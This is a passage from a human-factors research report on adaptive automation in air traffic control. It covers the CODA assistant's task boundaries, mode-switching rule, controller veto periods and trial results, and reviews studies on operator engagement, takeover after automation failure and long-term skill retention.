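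Measured performance is closer to what the employer cares about. The assistant could step in when handovers start to run late. But by then something has already gone wrong, and a person who mostly monitors may do too little for anyone to measure. The advantage of waiting is that the assistant doesn't interrupt a controller who is coping by herself.

An assistant that works from predicted workload can offer help earlier, before a rush begins, while the controller still has time to consider the offer. Flight plans and radar data show how many aircraft will enter the sector in the next few minutes, and roughly how many routine tasks they will bring. If she accepts and the predicted rush doesn't come, she has given up work unnecessarily.

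Physiological signals, such as brain activity, heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements, can be measured even when a person is doing nothing, so they might reveal a supervisor's drowsiness when it cannot be detected from their performance. But they are hard to interpret. Veyrié and colleagues point out that many other things affect the same signals, that findings conflict on how some mental states show up in the body, and that some effects appear late.

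Even when a sensor correctly detects stress, the controller may not need help. In *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, three former controllers told Marsman, Lingam and colleagues that some stress makes a controller more efficient. The team's design strategies therefore include having the assistant distinguish effective stress from ineffective stress, which is difficult to do with a sensor.

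A trigger also doesn't determine which remedy to use. If a controller is overloaded because 15 small tasks are waiting, the automation can help by taking some of them. If a trainee is overloaded by two aircraft on converging courses, there may be no small tasks to take. A good rule should therefore account for the traffic and the pending work as well as the person.

### Who may make the switch

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the term "flexible autonomy" for both adaptive and adaptable automation. In adaptive automation, the machine changes who does a task, which may surprise the controller. If she makes every change herself, as in adaptable automation, she has to manage the assistant just when she is busiest.

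Veyrié and colleagues describe CODA as a hybrid because the assistant can start a change and the controller can approve it, refuse it or take the task back. Earlier in the same project, Marsman and colleagues had provisionally assumed that the controller could not override the system.

When both the controller and the assistant can act, who does a task can depend on what happens if the controller doesn't reply. In *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025) had controllers try a Swedish assistant called DEMA. It showed requests for decisions in timed windows and took a default action if the controller did nothing. An expired timer doesn't show whether the controller agreed with that action or hadn't seen the window.

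### Which tasks CODA may take

CODA came out of a September 2023 to February 2026 project under SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management. CODA decides when to bring in help, but the project did not include the AI tools that would do the delegated work (Bonelli, 2025, *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*).

The first decision is which tasks CODA may touch at all. Veyrié and colleagues set five conditions, and a task has to meet every one:

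- It does not create, change or replace an instruction that affects separation or safety.
- It has no direct and immediate effect on the minimum distance between aircraft.
- It is limited in time and in its consequences.
- The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
- Nothing about the traffic, the radio or the coordination with other sectors makes it unclear whether CODA should have it.

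The same kind of task can fall on either side of this boundary. CODA may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but the controller handles speed changes that keep two aircraft apart. CODA may suggest a more direct route only if that route is free of conflicts. A transponder code change is normally routine, unless the aircraft is in trouble. If two flights may conflict, CODA leaves all tasks for both flights with the controller.

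The last condition is the hardest for a machine to check. A controller may delay an instruction on purpose, perhaps so that she can still change the order of arrivals, or because she sees two aircraft heading for a problem that isn't yet a formal conflict. CODA has no access to a plan that exists only in her head. Veyrié and colleagues recognise this and expect her to refuse the task or take it back. The division of tasks therefore depends partly on her noticing in time, when she is already busy.

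Swedish controllers made a similar distinction. Lundberg and colleagues found that the controllers accepted an assistant that coordinates a route with a neighbouring sector, but had doubts about one that resolves conflicts, because any aircraft might ask for a new route at any moment and they did not know how the assistant would respond. The controllers helped to create a third design, in which the assistant watches for when a flight can turn onto a direct route that avoids a restricted area. They trusted it to check for the restricted area, but wanted to check for conflicts themselves, which would take about ten seconds.

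CODA's designers call a task "critical" if it bears on safety, and they keep such tasks for the controller. The former controllers whom Marsman and colleagues consulted suggested using the word for any task that needs action within a limited time, and thought CODA could be a great help with those. Designers need to assess urgency and danger separately, because an urgent task can be harmless and a task that isn't due for ten minutes can affect the separation between aircraft.

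### Three modes

CODA works in one of three modes on the tasks it may take. The modes differ in who takes the first step and in what happens if the controller doesn't respond.

| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors the work and informs her | She keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking a task and waits for approval | She keeps the task |
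| Proactive-Strong | Starts to take a task, notifies her and gives her time to veto | CODA gets the task |

In Manual mode, she can still assign a task to CODA herself. In Proactive-Strong, she can take a task back until the *commit point*, when CODA begins to carry it out. After that, she can still resume responsibility for the task, but she has to use normal procedures to correct whatever CODA has done.

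Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes because controllers might lose track of which mode was active if there were more, but CODA could not offer help without imposing it if there were only manual and automatic modes.

### How CODA chooses the mode

CODA bases the choice on three quantities: traffic (T), the load of routine tasks (L) and the controller's mental state (M). It rates each as low, medium or high, which count as 1, 2 and 3, and does this once for the present and once for the near future. For each quantity X, it combines the two ratings into a score:

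S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p

X_c is the current rating and X_p the predicted one. The weights w_c and w_p add up to 1. A larger w_p makes CODA act earlier, but also makes it more dependent on forecasts. The largest of the three scores then determines the mode:

S = max(S_T, S_L, S_M)

Taking the largest score prevents two low scores from hiding a high one, as they could in an average. Veyrié and colleagues call M an index of "readiness", although a high value means that the controller has *little* capacity in reserve. They treat it as a measure of how much support she needs, not of whether she is fit for duty.

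Each step between modes has two thresholds, because a score hovering around a single threshold would keep switching CODA back and forth. CODA raises assistance when the score S reaches the upper threshold and lowers it only when S falls to the lower one. Engineers call this *hysteresis*. S must also stay past the threshold for a minimum time before CODA switches, and this time is normally at least as long for lowering assistance as for raising it.

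CODA also estimates how reliable its reading of the controller's mental state is. If its confidence is too low, or there is no reading, it ignores M and cannot enter Proactive-Strong, however heavy the traffic is. It can then only make recommendations. A controller who chooses not to wear sensors would therefore never get the strongest form of help.

### Following the mode through a rush

In an invented example, present traffic has a weight of 0.6 and forecast traffic a weight of 0.4. If traffic is medium now (2) and CODA forecasts high traffic (3), the traffic score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.

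Suppose CODA moves up to Proactive-Light when the score reaches 2.0 and back to Manual when it falls to 1.5. It moves up to Proactive-Strong at 2.6 and back to Proactive-Light at 2.1. It waits two minutes before raising assistance and five before lowering it. Task load and mental state never score higher than traffic, and CODA treats its mental-state reading as reliable. The ratings in each row hold until the time in the next row.

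| Time | Traffic now | Traffic predicted | Score | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:30 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | Manual |
| 15:40 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | Proactive-Light from 15:42 |
| 15:50 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | Proactive-Strong from 15:52 |
| 16:10 | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | Proactive-Strong |
| 16:20 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | Proactive-Light from 16:25 |
| 16:35 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Manual from 16:40 |

At 16:10, CODA stays in Proactive-Strong because the score of 2.2, though too low to enter that state, is high enough to remain in it. At 16:20, it stays in Proactive-Light for the same reason, with a score of 1.6.

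If a sensor comes loose at 16:00, CODA can no longer rely on its reading and drops to Proactive-Light in the middle of the rush. The controller then has to approve each new task she wants CODA to take. This is cautious if the danger is an assistant that does too much, but it takes help away at a bad time if the danger is an overloaded controller.

One of the published rules is flawed. It sends CODA from Proactive-Light to Manual whenever the mental-state reading is missing, although the accompanying text also allows it to stay in Proactive-Light. If engineers followed the rule literally, heavy traffic would return CODA to Proactive-Light after two minutes, since that step doesn't need a reading, and the missing reading would then send it back to Manual. CODA would keep switching between the two, which the double thresholds and waiting times are meant to prevent.

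The ratings are also coarse. With three levels and these weights, a score can take only nine values, so a threshold of 2.1 has the same effect as one of 2.15. Most of the judgement goes into deciding when traffic counts as medium or high, which has to be done separately for each sector.

### Checking the rule

Six ratings with three levels each give 3⁶ = 729 possible situations, too many for a controller to learn or a safety analyst to readily review. Veyrié and colleagues therefore also expressed the policy as a *decision tree*, a series of questions that ends in an instruction to increase automation, decrease it or leave it unchanged. They limited the tree to about four questions in a row. CODA can then explain a change with a short reason, such as high predicted traffic, and a designer can inspect each branch and remove an unsafe one.

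The designers also used short online questionnaires that described combinations of traffic, task load and mental state and asked people which response they considered right. They received 215 answers from project partners, students and expert controllers. These answers are useful for finding cases where the designers' assumptions differ from other people's. They can't show whether the rule would help anyone, and many came from people who have never worked as controllers.

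### What the controllers changed

The controllers had more influence in three workshops at ENAC in Toulouse, the French civil aviation university where some of CODA's designers work. Four researchers ran the sessions with thirteen participants. Eight were expert en-route controllers who taught at ENAC and each had more than 15 years' experience, three were student controllers, and two were engineering students specialising in data visualisation.

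Four of the experts and the student controllers attended the first workshop, in November 2023. The researchers first asked about the controllers' current work and which routine activities were a burden. They then asked what an assistant might do and which tasks it should never have. Two other experts and the engineering students reviewed a prototype in July 2024, and the last two experts reviewed the final one that October.

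The designers and the experts disagreed most clearly about the veto. The designers had given controllers five seconds to stop CODA from taking a task in Proactive-Strong. In the last workshop, the experts called this "much too short" and said ten seconds would be better, and fifteen better still. They also asked why they should lose a task that CODA had not yet started. The revised requirements include a longer or adjustable veto period and the right to reclaim a task until the commit point.

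A longer veto window also takes up more of the controller's attention. If CODA starts to take four tasks a minute, the average number of veto windows open at any moment is one-third with a five-second limit and one with a fifteen-second limit. With the longer limit, the controller nearly always has a decision waiting for her. The right to reclaim a task is probably the better remedy, because it lets her correct a mistake without watching for it.

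The controllers' feedback also changed the display. It originally had three columns, for tasks assigned to the controller, tasks assigned to CODA and tasks not yet assigned. The controllers found the third column awkward, so the designers removed it and put pending tasks between the other two. Each flight now appears as a card that moves across when responsibility for it changes, so a controller can quickly see who is responsible for each flight. A timeline next to the cards shows what is coming up.

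They wanted to see about five or six minutes ahead on that timeline, because a change of mode affects how they plan, and said three minutes becomes uncomfortable. They also asked for a symbol on the radar screen beside anything CODA had changed. They wanted to know very little about their own mental state, just a warning of fatigue when it mattered, with the details available if they wanted them. They suggested CODA could also alert a supervisor.

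Controllers also did not want long explanations. A controller gains very little from help if she has to read a paragraph before accepting it. When CODA proposes or makes a change, it shows a brief reason, the flight or task involved, and what the controller can do about it. She can request further detail.

These findings are good evidence about which designs would annoy or alarm experienced controllers, but weak evidence about controllers in general. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be unusually open to automation, and the rejection of the five-second veto came from a session with two of them. The researchers also worked from notes and deliberately let a single comment change the design if it concerned safety. That is sensible for a prototype, but it means the list of requirements does not show how many controllers would agree with each one.

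The prototype that controllers later used in a simulator was simpler than this design. It assigned whole flights instead of individual tasks and had two levels of autonomy.

### What would the rule do to skill?

Veyrié and colleagues did not test how CODA affects skill. The following analysis is this report's own, and applies their published rule to the kinds of loss described in earlier sections.

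In the illustration, the controller did the routine tasks herself until about 3:45 and again from about 4:40. In between, CODA first offered to take them and then started taking them. Suppose she has 30 handovers to prepare in a shift, 12 of them during the rush, and CODA takes those 12. The other 18 still give her practice, but never at preparing a handover while also keeping a full sector of aircraft apart.

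Doing two tasks at once is a separate skill, and without a refresher, Frank and Kluge's students retained it less well than the skill of performing a single fixed sequence. Practice in light traffic may also prepare an operator poorly for heavy traffic, since people seem to retain less when the test differs from the training.

The rule also makes it likely that she will have to take over tasks in heavy traffic, where she has stopped doing them. CODA holds few tasks when traffic is light, so a breakdown then adds almost nothing to her work. It holds many tasks mainly during a rush, so a breakdown that returns a dozen at once will usually come then.

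Relief at peaks can still be the right choice, even though it conflicts with practice. She still handles separation, the skill with the most at stake, at the busiest times. Withholding help during a real rush to keep her in practice would put passengers at risk today to prepare for a breakdown that may be rare. But an employer that provides relief at peaks cannot assume that ordinary shifts will keep her ready for a failure during one.

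Marsman and colleagues recognized part of the problem. One of their fourteen strategies is that CODA must not take on so many tasks, or such demanding ones, that the controller could not take them all back if CODA failed. Another is that controllers must remain "competent and current". The later rule sets no numerical threshold for either requirement. Its five conditions apply to each task separately, so a dozen tasks that are each harmless can add up to more than the controller could safely take back.

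CODA's response to drowsiness may also make it worse. At three in the morning, traffic and task load might both be low and forecast to stay low, so each scores 1.0. If CODA correctly detects that the controller is drowsy and rates her need for support as high both now and in the near future, M scores 3.0. The largest score determines the mode, so CODA moves up to Proactive-Strong and starts taking the few tasks she has. With less to do, she may become drowsier, and M will stay high.

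Veyrié and colleagues probably didn't intend this. In their description of the three quantities, M supports an increase in mode when traffic or task load is also high, but the formula lets M raise the mode on its own. Requiring at least a medium score for traffic or task load would stop CODA from taking a drowsy controller's last tasks, though it would not give her any more to do.

What she needs depends on why she is drowsy. If she is bored, making some decisions about real flights might wake her up, but if she has slept badly, she needs a break and a colleague to relieve her, and changing how many tasks she has won't help much. Marsman and colleagues listed underload as a state separate from overload, fatigue and stress. The later design loses that distinction because it combines estimates of several states into a single scale of support need. The decision tree could restore some of it,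 because it can recommend less automation and could learn that strain in light traffic usually isn't overload. The sensors may not yet be accurate enough for finer distinctions. Bonelli reports that in the project's trial, predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate than predictions of workload and fatigue.

The rule also is not based on recent practice. Its inputs are aircraft traffic, task load from pending or expected work, and the controller's mental state now and in the next few minutes. If one controller has prepared 40 handovers by herself this week and another has prepared none since the spring, CODA will treat them identically as long as their traffic and readings are the same.

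CODA might give more help to a controller who is out of practice. She has to work harder at the same task, so her strain may be higher in the same traffic. CODA would treat this as a need for support and take more tasks from her, which would leave her with even less practice. The accountants at AccComp went through a similar cycle without any sensors. Swedish controllers had a related worry, that they would lose skill if DEMA handled most situations and returned only some of the difficult ones.

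Better data would not be hard to get. CODA already uses logs of what controllers do at their workstations, and it can record each change of mode and each task they take back. From these logs, an employer could count how often each controller has done each kind of task herself. The count would need to include how heavy the traffic was each time. Otherwise the controller with 18 handovers a shift would appear to be in excellent practice, although she had not done one in heavy traffic for years.

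## Does adaptive delegation keep operators engaged?

If an automated assistant hands some work back to a controller in quiet periods, she might pay more attention during her shift, might take over better if the assistant stops, and might still be able to do the work unaided a year later. Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others. Researchers have tested the first many times, the second occasionally and the third almost never.

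### Ten minutes by hand

The best-known experiment on the first outcome returned an automated task to people for ten minutes. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants do three simulated flight tasks at once, over three half-hour sessions. Participants steered a marker and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which participants were supposed to catch.

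In the control group, the engine task stayed automated throughout. A second group took over the task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to automation. In a third group, only participants who had caught too few malfunctions by that point did the same.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collects earlier papers for the US Navy. Two of them appear to describe the same experiment, with 18 non-pilots. In the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught only about 35 per cent of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Two of the groups then did the task by hand for ten minutes, and caught about 62 per cent once the automation was back on. The control group caught roughly 30 per cent in the ten minutes after the others resumed automation. The advantage shrank over the rest of the experiment.

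In a related experiment, people caught more than 75 per cent of malfunctions when they did the engine task entirely by hand. The manual interlude therefore recovered much, but not all, of the accuracy they had lost by monitoring. Experienced pilots lost less, dropping from about 70 per cent by hand to 55 per cent with automation, and they also improved after a manual interlude.

Because the benefit faded, the researchers returned the task to the operators twice in about two hours. Detection stayed above its original level. They suggested that repeated returns might prevent poor monitoring indefinitely, but two returns are weak evidence for that.

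All these experiments measured how many malfunctions people noticed while the automation was running. This is a reasonable sign of engagement, but people might have noticed more because they were paying closer attention, because ten minutes of practice had made them better at reading the gauges, or because the manual period had reminded them that malfunctions happen. A control group that spent the ten minutes on some other manual task would have helped to separate these explanations.

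Avril, Cegarra and colleagues provide some evidence that attention is part of it. They recorded where people looked over 90 minutes. When the automation never failed, people looked at it less and less, but this decline was much smaller when they had planned periods of manual control. When the automation failed every time, people looked at it more and more, and planned manual periods reduced that increase too. The more people trusted the automation, the less they looked at it.

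The automation in the 1996 experiment missed malfunctions often enough for researchers to calculate a detection rate for each ten-minute period. Real equipment usually fails much less often. A supervisor who has seen no failure in two years may go back to ignoring the gauges much sooner than someone who saw several that morning.

The result is also weaker evidence for *adaptive* delegation than the title suggests. The second group followed a fixed schedule, while the third group's rule responded to each person's performance. But one of the Navy papers gives the cut-off as 57 per cent, and the average participant caught only 35 per cent, so most of the third group probably did the manual period anyway. If so, the two groups had nearly the same treatment, which would explain why they did about equally well. The experiment is good evidence for giving people work back at intervals, but it can't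 show whether a rule based on their performance works better than a fixed schedule.

### Letting brain signals decide

In the 1990s Pope and colleagues at NASA developed a system that used brain activity to choose the moment. Electrodes on the scalp pick up electrical rhythms of different speeds. Beta waves are fast and tend to accompany alert thinking, while alpha and theta waves are slower and tend to accompany relaxation or drowsiness. The *engagement index* compares the power of the fast waves with the power of the slow ones:

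index = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

The factor of 20 only changes the scale. If beta makes up 20 per cent of the signal's power and alpha and theta 25 per cent each, the index is 8. If beta then falls to 15 per cent and alpha rises to 35, the index drops to 5.

The system first records a person's baseline. If the index falls below the baseline, the person has to do a tracking task by hand, which should make her more engaged. If the index rises above it, the computer takes the task back. The system therefore pushes the person towards a middle level of engagement.

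*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* describes several earlier studies in which people tracked more accurately by hand with this system. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues then tested whether the benefit would extend to a second task done at the same time, monitoring an automated system for failures.

Their first experiment had 40 students. Half used the brain-based system. Each student in the other half, called a *yoked* control group, received the same switches at the same moments as one of the students using the system, regardless of their own brain signals. This comparison is strict because both groups got the same number of switches, but only the first group got them at moments that suited the person.

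Bailey and colleagues found no significant difference in performance on any task. The only benefit was that students who scored high on a complacency questionnaire had better situation awareness with the brain-based system. That result comes from about ten students in each group and needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

This null result suggests that matching the switches to a person's brain activity adds little, at least for college students in a single session. If so, an employer could get much of the same benefit from a simple schedule, without asking anyone to wear electrodes. The result does not show that switching itself is useless, because everyone in the experiment experienced switches.

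### Gains that depend on the comparison

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 experiments on adaptive automation. On average, the automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety-related outcomes, such as noticing critical events, by about 0.30. It reduced self-reported workload by about 0.50. These gains are moderate, but some experiments compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and others with manual work. Any automation might reduce workload compared with manual work, so the averages are weaker evidence for the benefit of adaptation itself than they appear.

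In a 2004 experiment, Kaber and Endsley varied both the level of automation and when it was on. According to Johnson, the level mostly determined how much of the main task people and the computer got done. Alternating between manual and automated periods improved performance on a second task, monitoring. People probably had attention to spare while the main task was automated. The improvement does not mean that they were more involved in the main task, which is the one they would have to take over.

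In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) report clearer gains in a military simulation. Participants supervised a drone and a ground robot while answering radio messages and monitoring a map for symbols that moved at unpredictable times, which they had to report. In one condition, participants identified the drone's targets by hand. In another, a computer always identified them. In the adaptive condition, the computer took over target identification only if a participant had been missing too many changes on the map.

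People noticed more changes, knew more about the situation and felt their workload was lower with either adaptive or constant automation than with none. Adaptive automation was better than constant automation for noticing changes and reducing workload.

The drone experiment took a task away from people who had too much to do, whereas the 1996 experiment gave one back to people who had stopped paying attention. Each drone mission lasted only about five minutes, so nobody had time to become bored or lose practice. The drone results support relieving overloaded supervisors, but they do not show whether adaptive delegation keeps underused ones engaged.

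Other experiments found no gain. In one that Johnson cites, by Sauer and colleagues from 2012, no form of automation clearly improved performance on the main task when stress was low. Automation triggered by a drop in performance also sometimes made people feel more burdened, tired and anxious than automation triggered by events or by the operators themselves. Operators who know that the machine will step in when they slip may feel tested. Across the 35 experiments, rules based on the person's state gave the largest gains, and rules based on performance gave the smallest and least consistent.

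That ranking is hard to reconcile with Bailey's null result, but the studies may have made different comparisons. Comparing a state-based rule with fixed automation measures the combined effect of switching and good timing, whereas the yoked design isolates timing.

### CODA's own trial

CODA, the assistant whose switching rule the previous section described, has had one trial with controllers in a realistic simulator. Bonelli, who leads the project, reports that four controllers took part in Madrid in March 2025. They talked by radio to people playing the pilots, and a yellow circle on the radar screen marked each flight the AI was handling. Traffic built up gradually in one scenario, declined in another, and had two sharp peaks in the third.

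With CODA, the controllers were more vigilant, had better situation awareness, and were less stressed and less tired. Aircraft also had fewer conflicts at peak traffic. The controllers' mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes partly to the time it takes to learn a new system and partly to having to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing.

With only four people, random differences between runs can easily hide a real change in workload or produce an apparent improvement in another measure. Bonelli's presentation gives the directions of the effects but not their sizes, and does not describe what the controllers worked with in the comparison. The project measured situation awareness with questionnaires, which is a weakness because controllers who are monitoring can lose awareness without noticing. Controllers trying a new system for a few days may also be more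 alert than they would be in its second year.

The project's news item, CODA (2025), lists workload among the improvements, which conflicts with the presentation. It also covers a workshop and a smaller simulation, so it may refer to an earlier result. It comes from the same team, so it isn't independent confirmation. The presentation is more specific and is the better guide to the final trial.

The project places CODA at technology readiness level 2 of 9, which means developers have worked out a concept and a possible use for it. The trial is evidence that controllers can work with such a system for a few days, and a reason to run a larger trial. CODA did not fail and return its flights to the controllers in any of the three scenarios, so the trial tested their engagement but not their ability to take over.

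### Who should make the switch?

The evidence on whether people should decide for themselves when to switch automation on looks contradictory. In their second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let students turn on automatic tracking by pressing a button, and gave a control group automatic tracking at the same times. Students with the button managed their fuel worse than the control group and reported a higher workload. Those who pressed it most often also tracked worse, but they may have pressed it more because they were struggling.

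An experiment in Morrison's collection found the opposite. People generally did slightly worse after a switch, but their performance dropped less when they had chosen when to switch. These results were preliminary, as the researchers had not finished the analysis.

Getting steady help from the automation took more effort in Bailey's experiment than in the Navy experiment. Each press in Bailey's experiment provided only ten seconds of automation, so operators had to keep pressing, while one decision in the Navy experiment provided two minutes. Deciding when to switch is itself a task, and it is probably worth giving to operators only if they don't have to do it often.

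Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this with 24 US Army aviators in 2025. Each aviator did four sessions of simulated flight tasks with an adaptive system based on a model of workload. Handoffs between aviator and automation were voluntary in two sessions and forced by the system in the other two. The team also varied *transparency*, meaning whether the display showed what the automation was doing and why.

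When handoffs were voluntary, aviators kept a better understanding of the situation through the change, relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking a task it was already handling. This supports the controllers who asked CODA's designers for a longer veto period.

The transparent display increased aviators' workload, although Vogl and colleagues had expected the opposite. Aviators also understood the situation better without the extra information, and transparency did not significantly increase their trust. The best combination was a voluntary handoff with the plainer display, and the worst was a forced handoff with the transparent one.

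Johnson, by contrast, recommends that adaptive systems show their current mode and preferably their reasons, because the experiments she reviewed linked transparency to better-calibrated trust. The disagreement may be about how much to explain, since constant explanations give operators more to read. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations on request or only in certain phases of a flight, which is close to what CODA's controllers wanted. Even then, the system should always show who is doing a task, because operators always need to know that.

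All four conditions in the Army study were adaptive, so the results can help a designer choose among kinds of adaptive automation but can't show that any of them is better than fixed automation.

Leaving the choice entirely to the operator may also have drawbacks. Harris, Hancock and Arthur, in Morrison's collection, let people turn on automation when they wanted it during a 100-minute session. At first, those managing their fuel worst used it most, but later, when people were more tired, those doing worst seldom used it. A tired person may not notice that she needs help, or may not want to think about one more thing. An assistant that offers help and waits for an answer would avoid some of this problem, because she would only have to accept.

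### What a switch costs

Switching a task between a person and automation takes effort in either direction. In *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, Rowan (2023) ran three studies of 40 people each and found that workload stayed elevated for a time after people switched between manual and automatic control. A controller who hands over a task at the start of a rush may therefore not feel relief immediately. If she gets the task back two minutes later, she may have made the effort of two switches for almost no benefit.

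In the Navy experiment with two-minute periods of automation, people switched 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes, and those who switched more often did worse. The researchers concluded that very long and very short cycles are both harmful. Attention drifts during long cycles, and short ones interrupt people too often. Nobody has established the best interval for real work, but it probably depends on how long it takes to pick up the task. For example, an operator can read an engine gauge in a second but may need a minute to understand a half-finished handover.

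The second drawback is that operators can lose track of which mode the system is in. Suppose the assistant returns a handover to the controller while she is talking to a pilot, and she misses the notice. She thinks the assistant is still coordinating the flight, but it has stopped, so nobody contacts the next sector. Rowan also reports that people had trouble telling which mode the system was in and that the prominence of its signals mattered. Fixed automation causes less of this confusion because the division of tasks rarely changes. The yellow circles in CODA's trial were one way to show who was doing what.

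### When the sensor is wrong

A system that responds to the operator's mental state adds a third drawback, because it will sometimes misjudge that state. Suppose, as an invented example, that a controller is disengaged for 5 minutes in every 100. A sensor correctly flags 4 of those minutes, but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 95. It then flags about 14 minutes, and she was paying attention in about 10 of them. False alarms will outnumber correct ones whenever lapses are rare and the sensor is only fairly good. If each flag causes a switch, most switches will interrupt someone who was working well.

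Waiting for several flags in a row would remove some false alarms but also delay help. The engagement index already works somewhat like this because it averages over 20 seconds and updates every two seconds, so it responds slowly to a sudden lapse.

Different measures of the same state can also disagree. In Harris and colleagues' experiment, people reported more fatigue as the session went on, but a flicker test used to detect fatigue showed no change. In *Dynamic Decision Aiding*, Hilburn found that in heavy traffic, people's pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were about the same size whether a task was always manual or always automated. Their pupils may already have been as wide as they could get. A system that relied on pupil size could not have identified which of these people needed help.

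Bonelli reports that in CODA's trial, brain signals gave reliable readings of all the states at the time, but the predictions of stress and vigilance were weaker and changed too little. An accurate reading of a controller's current state would not fully protect them from a bad forecast.

Finally, the supervisor has to watch the assistant, as the controllers in CODA's trial did. This could even help keep controllers engaged, because they are at least looking at the flights they check. But it also takes up attention that delegation may have been meant to free for separating aircraft.

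### Taking over after a planned or unplanned switch

Few of these experiments tested a takeover, and those that did mostly used planned ones. In one of the Navy experiments, 24 non-pilots worked by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then by hand again. On average they did 3.75 per cent better after the automated period than before it, probably because they were still learning. This is reassuring about short, expected changes, but employers worry more about a long period of automation that ends in a failure.

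In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*, Kim tested that case more directly. Eight participants monitored a fully automated air traffic control system while a tool asked them questions about the traffic to keep them engaged. Then the automation failed, and they had to resolve conflicts between aircraft by hand.

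The questions significantly reduced the peak in workload just after the failure, but did not clearly make the participants' control of the traffic safer or more efficient. The study had only eight participants, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. Or answering questions about traffic may keep someone informed without preparing her to decide what to do about it. Kim's tool never gave participants any of the work back, so the study tested a simpler alternative to adaptive delegation.

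A stronger test would combine the two designs. During a long quiet period, some controllers would get work back at intervals, others would only answer questions, and a third group would only monitor. The automation would then fail without warning, and researchers would measure how long controllers took to find the urgent flights and how many mistakes they made. Better detection of failures, as in the 1996 experiment, would let controllers start sooner, but detecting a failure is only part of taking over.

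### Does any of this preserve skill?

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists "maintains skills" among the benefits that studies of adaptive automation have shown, and cites seven of them together. One of the seven, the 1996 experiment, measured how many malfunctions people noticed over 90 minutes. Another, Bailey and colleagues' comparison, measured performance, awareness and workload during its sessions. Neither tested what people could do unaided weeks or months later. Hilburn says only that preliminary work suggests a possible benefit for manual skill.

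Johnson looked for evidence on long-term skill retention and found that none of the 35 experiments had measured it. Two came closer by having people do the task by hand after using automation, but they tested only short-term effects. In one, people who had used adaptive automation did about as well as those who had used fixed automation. In the other, manual performance declined slightly after adaptive automation, because the automation had handled critical parts of the task and people had practised them less.

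CODA's trial and the Army study did not measure it either, since both compared people's state and performance over a few sessions.

Regularly returning work to operators could still plausibly preserve their skill, because they would practise. A controller who spends 1,000 hours a year at her position, and works by hand for ten minutes in every 90, would get roughly 110 hours of practice a year. By comparison, a half-hour refresher slowed forgetting among Frank and Kluge's students.

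But a rule designed to keep operators engaged may give them back the wrong tasks. Ten minutes of reading engine gauges made people more watchful, and a few easy handovers might do the same for a drowsy controller. She could be attentive all year and still be out of practice at handovers in heavy traffic, because a rule like CODA's assigns those to the automation.

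## How can deployment and work schedules preserve practice?

The two controllers who reviewed CODA's final prototype also asked for training before it was introduced. They wanted to see the assistant work well for five or ten minutes in busy traffic, and said controllers don't want to lose time checking its work. They recommended "moderate use" so that controllers would keep their skills. Veyrié and colleagues concluded that control centres should start using such an assistant at low intensity, evaluate it in medium or heavy traffic but not in emergencies, and leave controllers enough meaningful work to limit skill decay.

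This advice is the opinion of two experts, and the researchers inferred the parts about low intensity and emergencies from it. The workshop did not measure whether controllers who use the assistant moderately keep more skill than those who use it constantly. The advice is still plausible, because practice slows forgetting.

"Moderate use" refers to how much of the work the assistant does, which is different from using it at moderate workload, which refers to when it does the work. In the earlier example, a controller has 30 handovers in a shift, 12 of them during a rush, and her assistant takes 12. If it takes the 12 in the rush, she never practises in heavy traffic. If it takes 12 from the quiet hours, she gets all the difficult practice but no help when she most needs it. If it takes eight from the rush and four from the quiet hours, she gets some practice in heavy traffic and some help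 with it. The assistant does 40 per cent of the handovers in each case, so a limit on use protects a particular skill only if it also covers the conditions in which she does her share.

The controllers' wish to avoid checking also conflicts with their wish to keep their skills. When the assistant is good enough to leave unchecked, controllers lose the practice that checking gave them, as the accountants at AccComp did. As the assistant becomes more reliable, more of their practice has to come from elsewhere.

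### Introducing automation in steps

*Staged deployment* means introducing automation in steps, each conditional on evidence from the one before. If the aim is to protect skill, that evidence has to include tests of unaided performance. A control centre could proceed like this:

1. Before the assistant arrives, test every controller without it, in light traffic and in heavy traffic, and keep the scores.
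2. Give the assistant one or two routine tasks, such as transponder code changes, in some sectors only. The other sectors carry on as before.
3. Every three months, repeat the unaided tests in both groups with new traffic of the same difficulty. In some of the tests, let the assistant run for a while and then fail without warning.
4. Expand, hold or withdraw the assistant according to a rule agreed before the first test.

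The centre needs the second group because people improve at a test by repeating it, which could hide a loss of skill. It also needs to leave enough time between tests. Many skills fade over months, so a two-week trial would probably show no loss.

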